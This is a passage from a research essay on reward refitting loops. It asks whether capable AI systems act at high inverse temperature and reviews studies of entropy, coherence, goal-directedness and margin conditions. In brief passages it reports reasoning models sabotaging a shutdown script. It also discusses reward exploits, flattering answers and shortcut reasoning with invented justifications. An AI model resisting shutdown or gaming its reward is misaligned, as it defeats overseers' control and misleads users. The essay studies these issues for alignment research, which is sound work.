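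In the bluffing game, λ doesn't rise with capability either. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, has the highest λ, and Gemini 2.0 has a higher one than its successor. Pechon-Elkins and Chun warn against treating these numbers as measures of rationality. The payoff formula they used to fit λ differs from the payoffs in the game the models played. The sampling temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, also affects λ. A fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as λ did. Rewording the instructions without changing the payoffs raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate on low numbers from 8% to about 65%, but left Claude Haiku's near 59%.

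The same study shows that a low λ can be misleading. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns more in any single round, the models with usable data cooperated about 90% of the time. Yet their fitted λ was almost zero, the value for players who choose at random. Their behaviour was highly predictable, but it did not follow the payoff formula that the fit assumed.

In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran 22 language models through 13 games. Three reasoning models, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, led in most of the games, which looks more favourable to the view. Smaller models matched or beat them in some games, so size alone did not decide the ranking. The fit sets λ equal to a player's depth of reasoning times a scaling factor for the game, so it assumes that deeper reasoners respond more sharply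 to payoffs and can't serve as evidence that they do.

The Boltzmann form itself may not suit AI players. Zhao and colleagues collected 201,600 decisions from six versions of GPT-5 and found that a model allowing correlated choices fitted play between AI systems better overall than a quantal response equilibrium. The correlated model has more adjustable parameters, so it was likely to fit somewhat better.

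### What models do when a prize changes

Foster's experiment in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) comes closer to testing the claim because it changes a payoff, though it does not estimate λ. One player wants to match the other's choice, and a multiplier k sets the prize for matching on the action Top. Against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action, Top and Bottom are worth the same when k = 2. When k = 8 and the base prize is $10, Top is worth $45 on average and Bottom $15. In equilibrium, the matching player chooses Top half the time whatever the prize, because the opponent adjusts.

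Six models took part with reasoning switched on, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At k = 8 they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% for human players in an earlier experiment. At k = 2 they nearly always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, so the models chose Top about half the time without randomizing. Raising the prize therefore moved them from almost always Bottom to almost always Top when the prompt listed Bottom first, but barely changed their choices when it listed Top first.

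An argmax policy that breaks ties by listing order would behave almost the same way. Reasoning may contribute to this sharpness. With reasoning off, listing order or labels strongly affected the three models that Foster could run in both modes. Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in 78% of replies, and Qwen3.8 chose an action 29 percentage points less often when its label was J than when it was F. This fits the idea that more computation lets a model's choices follow payoffs more closely.

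The experiment is evidence that the models respond to a large change in payoff, but it doesn't show how they would react if Top became better by only a few cents. The slope near a tie depends on that reaction. Multiplying all the prizes by ten moved no model's average choice by more than 4.4 percentage points. Either a very high λ or a habit of comparing prizes by their ratios would explain this. The six models also responded to k almost equally strongly, so the results aren't evidence that responsiveness grows with capability. The models also read the new prize in a prompt, whereas in a refitting loop a developer retrains the policy on a new reward.

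### Entropy during reinforcement learning

We should expect training to raise λ. Suppose each training step multiplies the probability of every answer by exp(ηv), where v is the answer's reward and η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t steps, the policy is proportional to π₀ exp(ηtv), where π₀ is the starting policy. This is a Boltzmann policy with λ = ηt. If π₀ is uniform, the policy's entropy falls as its expected reward rises. Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, its objective is also maximized by a policy that always gives a highest-scoring answer.

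Measurements often match this pattern. They come mostly from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, for instance in mathematics. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a blog summary of the study of the same name, describes experiments on eleven open models from four families, with no KL penalty. Entropy fell steadily towards zero while scores rose. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had dropped by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gains. The fitted relation between the score R and the entropy H is

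R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants. The score reaches its ceiling, b − a, when the entropy is zero. *No Free Lunch* (2025) also reports that performance rose as entropy fell. Entropy can fall without full saturation, too. In a training run for a search agent in *What Broke & Why* (2026), it slid from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as the agent stopped exploring.

Higher capability does not always come with lower entropy, however. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and added an entropy bonus whenever its entropy fell below the starting level. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and overtook that of the same model trained without the bonus, whose entropy collapsed. The correlation between entropy and average score over the course of training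 ranged from −0.89 on a coding test to +0.63 on an instruction-following test. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes conflicting findings on whether low entropy helps or harms performance.

Entropy can also change for reasons unrelated to the reward. Many training algorithms use clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the clipping limits affected entropy even when the rewards were random.

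Jin and colleagues found another departure from the Boltzmann picture. A higher λ should widen the gap in log probability between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. Instead, training narrowed the gap and raised the probabilities of both correct and incorrect responses, which means the model had become more confident in general.

These experiments don't establish that larger models end with lower entropy. In the study of eleven models, entropy approached zero in every case, so any final difference by size would be small. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the ranking of methods by score did not match their ranking by entropy. One method brought entropy close to zero early in training at both sizes, but the larger model was more capable at this similar entropy, scoring 71% on a mathematics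 test compared with 61% for the smaller one.

Low entropy also does not determine how a policy would respond to a changed reward, because that depends on where retraining starts. In the simplified picture, suppose that two answers start out equally likely, t steps of training favour one of them, and a refit then reverses the gap between their rewards. If the developer restarts from the original policy and trains for t steps again, the preference reverses completely, and a larger t makes the change sharper. If training instead continues from the current policy, the first t steps only bring the answers back to an even split, so the longer the earlier training lasted, the slower the policy is to change.

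## The case that capability is not inverse temperature

The inverse temperature λ is how much the log odds between two actions change per unit of difference in their rewards. The objection to the low-temperature view is that λ depends on the units of the reward and on a setting the developer chooses, so a highly capable system can have almost any λ.

### Reward units and the developer's setting

Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling λ, so nobody can infer λ from a system's behaviour without first fixing the units of reward. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a mouse that moves towards cheese 80% of the time. If the reward is +1 for finding the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best-fitting λ is 0.69. If the rewards are +2 and −2, it is 0.35, although the mouse is just as good at finding cheese.

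This means λ can't be an absolute measure of skill, but it doesn't affect the convergence condition. In the bound ε ≤ Bρλ/2, ρ is the largest change in any score per unit change in the reward model's parameters. Doubling the rewards doubles ρ, so only the product ρλ matters. An overseer can still ask whether a more capable system has a higher λ when both systems train on the same reward model.

In KL-penalized training, the developer sets the inverse temperature, λ = 1/τ, by choosing the penalty coefficient τ. Two base models that reach the optimum at τ = 0.1 have the same worst-case sensitivity, λ/2 = 5, however much they differ in capability. They can still respond differently to a particular refit because their starting policies differ. In the earlier example, the two answers started out equally likely, and a refit reversed the plain answer's reward lead of 0.02. At this temperature, that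 reduced the share of plain answers from 55% to 45%. If a more capable model starts out giving the plain answer 90% of the time, the same refit reduces its trained version's share only from 92% to 88%.

Capability can also have the opposite effect. Suppose an exploit takes skill to find, so the weaker base model produces it once in 10,000 responses and the stronger one once in ten. If the exploit first earns the same reward as honest answers and a refit then raises its reward by 0.1, its share goes from 0.01% to 0.03% in the weaker model and from 10% to 23% in the stronger one. The share rises more in the stronger model, at the same temperature, because its base model already produced the exploit more often.

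The equal bound assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the reward keeps its units. A more capable model might get closer to the optimum in the same number of steps. Some algorithms divide the rewards in each batch by their spread. If the scores in a batch differ by about 0.02, this makes λ = 10 act roughly like λ = 500 on the original scale. So a policy can become more sensitive to reward changes as it settles on responses with similar scores, even if the developer hasn't changed τ.

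### Randomness, consistency and responsiveness

People use "temperature" for three different properties. Sampling randomness is how much a system's output varies across runs of the same prompt. Consistency is how steadily it pursues whatever aim it has. Responsiveness is how much its behavior changes when the reward changes. Only this third property matters for the convergence condition.

A policy that gives a long answer to every question, whatever the reward model, has no sampling randomness and so looks like an exact optimizer, but its sensitivity to reward changes is zero. A chat model might choose at random among a thousand phrasings of a plain answer, then switch to a thousand phrasings of a flattering one as soon as flattery scores higher. Its output is very random, yet it responds to that change as sharply as an argmax policy.

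Randomness and consistency can also vary separately. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, point out that a perfectly coherent agent may give conflicting answers if the question is ambiguous or the agent has no preference. They cite experiments in which models had to choose which country's citizens to save. The choices varied, but when other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o took it every time. Conversely, a model sampled at temperature zero gives one answer to each prompt, but it may still pursue different aims when the wording changes.

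A system can also be consistent without being responsive, for example if it pursues an aim from early training that later rewards barely affect. A model that flatters in half its conversations and criticizes needlessly in the rest has no consistent aim, but a refit might easily shift the split to 90–10.

To try to exclude ambiguity and indifference from a test of consistency, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions, each with a single clear reading and either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They sampled each model 20 times per question and used a language model to sort the responses into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. Chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question.

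Versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on narrow tasks were less consistent. One version, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked 20 times who it was. Most of the fine-tuned versions did as well as before on a school mathematics test, so narrow training can reduce consistency with little change in this measure of capability. But the two least consistent versions lost 16 and 20 points on the test, so a loss of capability may explain part of their inconsistency.

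### Reasoning about the grader during a task

A new reward usually affects a deployed model only through retraining. If the overseer refits the reward model but doesn't update the policy's parameters, the policy behaves the same, however capable it is. How much the policy responds to a new reward therefore depends on the whole retraining process, including its starting point, its length and its penalty on drift.

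If a model works out during a task how someone will grade its answer, and adapts to that, its behaviour can follow a new grader without any retraining. The bound λδ/2 does not limit this shift, because it compares an old policy with a new one in the same situation. Prompts that describe the old and new graders are different situations, and even the starting policy may behave very differently in them.

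Graham and colleagues report that reasoning models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down in the middle of a task, but largely stopped once the prompt explicitly said that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing. A model that has to infer what its grader wants may guess wrong, and its behaviour then follows the guess instead of the actual reward model. Greater capability should make such guesses more accurate and let a model detect smaller differences between graders, so the link between capability and responsiveness is more plausible when the model has to infer what the grader wants.

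### Whether capable models err consistently

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes are almost entirely scatter.

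For example, suppose each question has two possible answers and the model gets a question wrong with probability e. If we measure error by squared distance, the bias term is 2e², the variance is 2e(1 − e), and their sum is 2e. A model that gets each of ten questions wrong 10% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.9. A model with the same accuracy that always gets nine right and always gets the tenth wrong has an error-incoherence of 0. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on KL divergence, and found similar patterns with other versions.

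They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were frontier reasoning models in mid-2025, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and safety questions about topics such as self-preservation. They generally took at least 30 samples per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they took three samples with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt.

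Their most robust finding is that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. They also split the attempts at each question at the median length, which controls for harder questions taking more reasoning. The longer attempts had almost the same accuracy but less consistent errors. This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency. On some questions, a long argument may be able to make more answers plausible than a short one can.

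The effect of scale depended on difficulty. Hägele and colleagues grouped the general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. In a separate experiment, small transformers learned to imitate an algorithm that finds the minimum of a quadratic function, and bias again fell faster than variance as the models grew.

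### Criticisms of the finding on scale

RobertM's post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) argues that the evidence on scale favors the opposite conclusion, because larger models' errors became more consistent or did not change in most of the experiments. For the Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. The post also objects that the small transformers failed because they lacked ability, so their bias is little evidence of how a capable system with a wrong goal would behave.

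The criticism is mainly about how error-incoherence is defined. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has almost the highest possible error-incoherence, although it hardly ever errs. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. One of the paper's authors replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word for the consistency of errors across samples, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

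Graham and colleagues reanalysed the study's raw data and reported that most conventional measures of consistency improve with scale. The two-answer example suggests how both results can hold. If a model's error rate on a question falls from 40% to 10%, it gives the same answer more often, so it is more consistent in the ordinary sense. But its error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9, because the remaining errors are rare departures from a correct average.

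Error-incoherence also can't be used to measure sensitivity, because it is a share of the error, while sensitivity is a slope with respect to the reward. Suppose a Boltzmann policy has λ = 4 and chooses between two answers whose rewards differ by 0.5. It gives the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. Its error-incoherence on this question is 0.88 if that answer is correct and 0.12 if it is wrong, but its slope is the same in both cases. Raising λ moves error-incoherence towards 1 if the higher-scoring answer is correct and towards 0 if it is wrong, so a change in error-incoherence does not show whether λ has gone up or down.

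The paper is therefore evidence against the assumption that capable systems are consistent, and only indirectly against high sensitivity. It also mostly concerns tasks with well-defined correct answers, where Hägele and colleagues believe there was little reward misspecification. When the training objective itself is wrong, they worry that the resulting bias will come to dominate the error as variance and the model's other biases shrink with capability. Refitting loops exist because the reward is wrong in some way, so this worry applies to them, and it is closer to the low-temperature view.

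### Measuring goal-directedness apart from capability

Some researchers have tried to measure directly how strongly a system pursues a goal. MacDermott and colleagues start from the idea that a system is goal-directed to the extent that assuming a goal helps to predict its behaviour. For each level of performance, they consider the most random policy that achieves it. When there is a single decision, these are Boltzmann policies, one for each λ. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, and with k possible actions it is

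the maximum over λ of E[log π_λ(action)] + log k,

where π_λ is the Boltzmann policy and E averages over what the system actually does. The term log k subtracts the score of a uniform guess.

For the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting policy has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a uniform guess. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change the measure, because it takes the best fit over every λ.

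MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on agents that cross a windy grid beside a cliff. Agents scored lower the more often they acted at random. But an optimal policy also scored lower when the goal was enlarged from one square to several, because reaching a large goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. These policies were all exactly optimal, so the measure does not track λ.

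The measure does not track responsiveness either. If the goal can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, so a policy that always gives long answers counts as fully directed at giving long answers. The measure also describes behaviour only in the situations the system normally meets, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score can change when those situations do.

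Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness relative to what a model is able to do:

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its capabilities − random performance).

If random choices produce a 15 cm tower on average, and a model could build an 18 cm tower using its full abilities but actually builds a 17 cm one, its goal-directedness is 2/3. A weak model can still score 1 by using its full abilities.

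To estimate how well a model would perform if it fully used its capabilities, the researchers tested the parts of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements that it could repeat as often as it liked. The researchers first measured how accurately the model could estimate the height of one block, then simulated the towers it could build with that accuracy. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all without extended reasoning.

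Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed. The ranking of models by goal-directedness was fairly similar across tasks but did not closely follow capability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. Encouraging models in their instructions helped, but not enough to make them fully use their abilities.

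This is the clearest evidence in these studies that capability and the pursuit of a given goal can differ. But the models tested are well behind newer systems, and the researchers excluded reasoning models because those models kept making up the environment's replies. The goal also came from the prompt, so the results don't show how the models would respond to retraining on a new reward.

Even separating goals from abilities is hard from behaviour alone. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B navigate text mazes. Its moves became less accurate and more random as the mazes grew larger and more complicated. In a behavioural fit, this change could be mistaken for weaker pursuit of the goal. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

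The researchers then trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal's. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some apparent mistakes may have been reasonable moves based on an inaccurate map. Other mistakes look more like distraction. When a maze contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. A single λ fitted to the model's moves would combine the effects of mistaken beliefs and distraction by an irrelevant object.

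### Competition and the choice of temperature

Defenders of the low-temperature view can accept that developers choose τ but argue that competition pushes them to lower it. Everitt and colleagues remark that developers already have plenty of incentives to make models more goal-directed. RobertM similarly points to the effort that leading laboratories put into systems that reliably solve very hard problems over long periods. If the same pressure raises both capability and λ, the two will rise together even though neither determines the other. The eleven models in the entropy study described earlier were trained without a KL penalty.

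These remarks concern incentives, and neither source tracks the penalties developers have used. The incentive to lower τ also depends on how reliable the reward is. When a program can check whether an answer is correct, stronger optimization tends to produce more correct answers. With a learned reward model, stronger optimization can reduce true quality, as it did in the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment. A developer who notices the loss has a commercial reason to keep the penalty.

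Better reward models would weaken that reason and allow a lower τ. But they should also need smaller corrections, and the bound on how far each refit can move the policy depends on λ times the size of the correction. That bound stays the same if the corrections shrink in proportion to τ, and rises if competition lowers τ faster than reward models improve.

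## The case that the worst-case bound overstates the effect

If capable systems do act at a high inverse temperature λ, their worst-case effective sensitivity, λ/2, is also high. But a policy responds that strongly only when it is evenly split between two options or groups of options. If the starting policy favours neither option, an even split requires a tie in reward. How much behaviour changes after a refit then depends mainly on how many decisions are near-ties, which the bound does not take into account.

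### The slope at a fixed gap

Take a decision between two options whose rewards differ by Δ, and let σ be the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A Boltzmann policy chooses the better option with probability σ(λΔ). As the gap changes, this probability changes at a rate of

λσ′(λΔ) = λσ(λΔ)(1 − σ(λΔ)).

At a tie the rate is λ/4 per unit of gap, the slope behind the λ/2 bound. Away from a tie, raising λ has two opposing effects. It magnifies the response to a change in the gap, but it also pushes the probability towards 1, where it has little room left to move. These figures follow from the formula for a gap of 0.1:

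| λ | Probability of the better option | Rate at this gap | Rate at a tie, λ/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 1.97 | 2.5 |
| 15.4 | 0.823 | 2.24 | 3.85 |
| 30 | 0.953 | 1.36 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.005 | 25 |

For a fixed gap Δ, the rate peaks at about 0.224/Δ, when λΔ is about 1.54, and then falls towards zero as λ grows. At a gap of 0.1, the rate never exceeds 2.24 at any temperature, and at λ = 100 the worst-case figure is more than 5,000 times the actual rate.

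However, the rate describes only small changes, and an overseer usually refits to change what the policy does. If a refit takes the gap from 0.1 to −0.1 at λ = 100, the probability falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. That is an average rate of 5 per unit of gap, about a thousand times the rate before the refit but still only a fifth of the worst case. Raising λ further would not increase this average. A complete reversal between gaps of 0.001 and −0.001 would have an average rate of 500, so how much the bound overstates the effect depends on how often gaps are that small.

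### Averaging over many decisions

A chat model faces many prompts, and the signed gap, meaning the reward of a plain answer minus that of a flattering one, varies between them. Averaged over prompts, the rate at which a Boltzmann policy changes with the gap is a weighted average of the density of signed gaps. The weights form a bell curve centred on a gap of zero, and they total 1 at every λ. Raising λ makes the curve taller and narrower, so fewer decisions respond, but those that do respond more strongly. As λ goes to infinity, the average rate tends to the density of gaps at zero, which can be small.

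Suppose the signed gaps are uniform between −1 and 1, so their density is ½, and a refit raises every gap by 0.02. An exact optimizer changes its answer only where the gap was between −0.02 and 0, which is 1% of prompts. A direct calculation gives the corresponding figures for Boltzmann policies:

| λ | Average change over all prompts | Largest possible change on one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46% | 0.5% |
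| 10 | 1.00% | 5% |
| 100 | 1.00% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | nearly 100% |
| Argmax | 1% | 100% |

Beyond λ = 10, a lower temperature hardly affects the average, although the worst case keeps growing.

The average is also the relevant quantity for the convergence condition ε < m/L, which concerns the overseer's data as a whole. If she draws prompts from the same distribution each round, the total variation distance between two rounds of data is the average of the distances on the separate prompts. Suppose that the density of signed gaps never exceeds φ, whichever reward model she deploys. In the earlier notation, a unit change in the parameters changes any score by at most ρ, and no two outcomes are more than B apart. Then

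ε ≤ 2Bρφ.

This bound doesn't contain λ, so it holds even for an exact optimizer. With m = L, B = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the worst-case guarantee requires λ below 20, while the new bound requires φ below 5. If the gaps are spread evenly between −w and w, φ is below 5 whenever w is above 0.1.

Statisticians call this kind of assumption a margin condition. It limits how often small gaps occur:

P(0 < gap ≤ u) ≤ C uᵃ.

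Here the gap is the absolute difference between the best option and the next best, and C and a are constants. Earlier work on classification used the condition, for example *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition*. *Faster Rates for Policy Learning* (2017) applies it to the choice of actions and relates a = 1 to the gap having a bounded density near zero. Smaller values of a allow more near-ties.

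According to *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a given problem generally meets the condition with some positive exponent a. That is enough to prove that a system learns good decisions quickly, but the condition bounds the average sensitivity of exact optimizers only if a is at least 1. Suppose the share of gaps below u is √u, so a = ½. Narrowing every gap by 0.01 then switches 10% of decisions, which is 10 times the change. Narrowing every gap by 0.0001 switches 1%, which is 100 times the change, and this ratio grows without limit as the change shrinks.

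With a continuous range of actions, some actions are always almost as good as the best one, so the gap between the best and the next best is no longer informative. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) instead assumes that an action at distance d from the best one is worse by at least g dᵖ. The quadratic cost on movement discussed earlier corresponds to p = 2. Decisions with a small g are the main concern, because many distant actions are nearly as good as the best one.

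Each refit of the reward model also changes the gaps, so a limit on near-ties that holds under the first model may not hold under the fifth. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) draws this distinction for an algorithm that revises its value estimates each round, and shows when a limit that holds for the optimal values also holds for the estimates. If the estimates are within δ of the optimal values, a gap that is now u was at most u + 2δ at the optimum. When u is at least δ, this multiplies C by at most 3ᵃ. The limit therefore still holds after a small refit, with this larger C, except for gaps smaller than the change the refit makes.

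### The loop with varied responders

The averaging argument is hard to apply to the left-right loop, in which an overseer penalizes the more common of two bad habits. Everyone in the loop faces the same pair of rewards, and the penalties themselves push those rewards towards a tie, which they reach at the stable point, where the two habits are equally common.

Variation among the responders can still stabilize it. Suppose that many exact optimizers respond to the penalties, each with a private preference for flattery over criticism, and that these preferences are uniform between −w and w. As before, x is the share of flattering responses minus the share of critical ones, and κ is the strength of the correction. An optimizer flatters if its preference exceeds κx, so the share that flatters is (w − κx)/(2w) as long as κx stays within the range of preferences. Each round therefore replaces x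 by

−(κ/w)x.

The loop converges when the spread w is greater than κ, even though every responder is an exact optimizer. Starting from x = 0.2 with κ = 1, a spread of w = 2 gives −0.1, 0.05, −0.025, continuing towards zero. With w = 0.5, the sequence is −0.4, 0.8, −1, 1, and it then keeps alternating between −1 and 1. Near the even split, the crowd responds like a Boltzmann policy with λ = 2/w. The same calculation applies to one exact optimizer that answers many prompts, if the prompts differ in how strongly they favour flattery.

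Economists have proved more general results of this kind. Ely and Sandholm (2004), in *Evolution in Bayesian Games I*, consider a large population whose members each choose their best action exactly but value the outcomes differently. If the distribution of preferences has a bounded density, then under mild further conditions the population's best response is essentially unique and changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in the population's behaviour. The result depends on averaging the change over the population. When 1% of members switch actions, the average change is 0.02 on their scale, but the change for each member who switches is 2, the maximum. *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (2018) assumes the needed property directly, by limiting the share of members whose best option changes when the population's behaviour changes slightly.

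The idea appeared earlier in demand theory. *Smoothing Demand by Aggregation with Respect to Wealth* (Dierker, Dierker and Trockel, 1980) studies a market where a consumer may jump from one bundle of goods to another when prices change slightly. If wealth varies smoothly among consumers, average demand is still smooth at almost all prices, and its slope depends on the few consumers who can just afford to switch. But Dierker and colleagues warn that a continuous demand curve can be too steep to distinguish easily from a jump. The varied loop has the same weakness. With κ = 1 and w = 0.05, each swing is twenty times as large as the last until the whole population moves together.

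Copies of one AI model may vary very little, and Ely and Sandholm's theorem does not cover a population with identical preferences. A million copies that answer the same prompt under the same reward model have the same reward gap between the two answers, so they all switch at the same point. Any smoothing then has to come from differences between prompts, and even these may not help if retraining changes a general tendency to flatter instead of adjusting each answer separately.

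The kind of variation also matters. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) studies people who can change their features, at a cost, so that a classifier accepts them. A perfectly informed person either moves exactly to the acceptance threshold or doesn't move at all. Giving people different costs changes who moves, but everyone who moves still goes to the threshold, so people pile up there and leave a gap just below it.

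Retraining can fail to settle even if only a few people behave differently from the rest. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no stable threshold exists in their one-dimensional setting if some randomly chosen people never change their features and everyone else responds exactly. Suppose the threshold is higher than it would need to be if nobody gamed it. The only people just below it are then those who never move, so the decision-maker can lower it and classify them more accurately without misclassifying any more of the others. Once she lowers it far enough, unqualified people move up to the new threshold, and the next refit raises it again. In a simulation with 100,000 people, retraining oscillated noticeably even when only about 1% never moved, but it converged when everyone responded exactly.

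The refit in this example minimizes the number of classification errors, which is not a smooth loss, so Perdomo and colleagues' theorem does not apply. An overseer who fits a hard pass mark could face the same problem, with many responses scoring just above it. To address this, Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that each person responds to a slightly different, noisy version of the threshold. The cluster just above the threshold then spreads out, and a stable point exists even when some people never respond.

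They also collect evidence on which model fits human behaviour. Lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620 for prime-rate loans, but credit scores in a 2003 dataset showed no jump there. Restaurant ratings on Yelp showed no significant jump at the points where the site rounds them up to the next half star. In a field experiment in Kenya, people who knew exactly how an app scored them tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but their responses varied widely.

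On New York's school exit exams, by contrast, the distribution of scores jumped at the pass marks before reforms in 2012, because the teachers who graded the exams deliberately raised students' scores just enough to pass. The teachers knew the rule and controlled the score directly. A capable AI system that can predict its score and adjust its response precisely may resemble these teachers more than loan applicants. If so, evidence of smooth responses in human populations would not apply to it.

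### How little measured reward is at stake

A further reason to discount the worst case is that a policy moves easily only between options that score almost the same. Suppose the policy acts on values v̂ that differ from the correct values v by at most δ. Let a* be the correct best option and â the one that the policy picks. Since â scores at least as well as a* under v̂,

v(â) ≥ v̂(â) − δ ≥ v̂(a*) − δ ≥ v(a*) − 2δ.

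The policy therefore loses at most 2δ, however abruptly its choice changes. By the same argument, it loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) in total discounted reward over many steps, where δ is now the error in each reward.

*Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) strengthens this with a margin condition, in a theory of systems that search for mathematical proofs. Since an error of δ can't change the choice where the gap exceeds 2δ, the policy can lose up to 2δ only on the remaining decisions. If the share of gaps up to u, ties included, is at most C uᵃ, the average loss on a single decision is at most

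C(2δ)ᵃ⁺¹.

With a = 1, halving the error cuts this limit to a quarter. In the example with uniform gaps, a refit that raises every gap by 0.02 switches 1% of decisions. Those decisions lose 0.01 on average, so the average loss over all decisions is only 0.0001.

By the same reasoning, a higher temperature reduces average reward only slightly. The usual bound on how far a Boltzmann policy's value falls short of the best policy's shrinks as 1/λ. In *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing*, Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that the shortfall shrinks as 1/λ¹⁺ᵃ under a limit on near-ties with exponent a. For the uniform gaps above, the shortfall is about 0.82/λ², or 0.008 at λ = 10. A developer who lowers λ from 1,000 to 10 loses less than 0.01 in average reward and reduces the worst-case sensitivity a hundredfold.

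However, these losses are all in measured reward, which is only a proxy. Suppose a flattering answer and a plain one differ by 0.005 on the reward model, while the plain answer is worth 1 to the user and the flattering one −1. An error of 0.01 can switch the policy from the plain answer to the flattering one. The loss in measured reward is at most 0.02, but the user loses 2. No multiple of δ limits the true loss, because the reward model contains no information about the difference in value to the user.

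Xu argues that such ties are common for language models. In chess or Go, winning is the whole aim, so it matters little which of two equally good moves a program plays, but a language model's text is itself the product. If a reward model scores only the final answer to a problem, sound reasoning earns the same reward as a shortcut followed by an invented justification. Xu calls the resulting model a "clever slacker" because it does only what the reward requires.

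The averaging argument gives some protection here too. If only 1% of decisions switch and no switch makes the user worse off by more than 2, the average true loss is at most 0.02. But the bound is this small only when near-ties are rare, and a reward that ignores something important tends to produce many of them.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

When a program marks answers as correct or incorrect, all correct answers tie exactly. A bound on the density of small positive gaps doesn't cover these ties. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* points out that a margin condition with a positive exponent rules out exact ties if it also covers a gap of zero. Any tied decisions therefore need separate treatment.

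Suppose that 30% of decisions are exact ties and the rest have signed gaps uniform between −1 and 1. The average rate of change per unit of gap is then about

0.3 × λ/4 + 0.7 × ½.

The average sensitivity is 1.1 at λ = 10 and 75 at λ = 1,000. With ties, lowering the temperature raises even the average sensitivity without limit, in proportion to the share of ties. An exact optimizer that breaks ties by coin toss changes 15% of its responses if a refit favours one side of every tie, even slightly.

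Exact ties are also realistic in other fields. Whitehouse and colleagues study the choice of medical treatments, where two treatments may have the same expected effect on many patients, and they say it is unrealistic to assume, as is common, that this never happens. Their estimate of the best achievable outcome works with any number of ties, because a patient's expected outcome is the same under either of two equal treatments. A refitting loop, however, is affected by ties because it depends on which option the policy chooses as well as on how much reward it earns.

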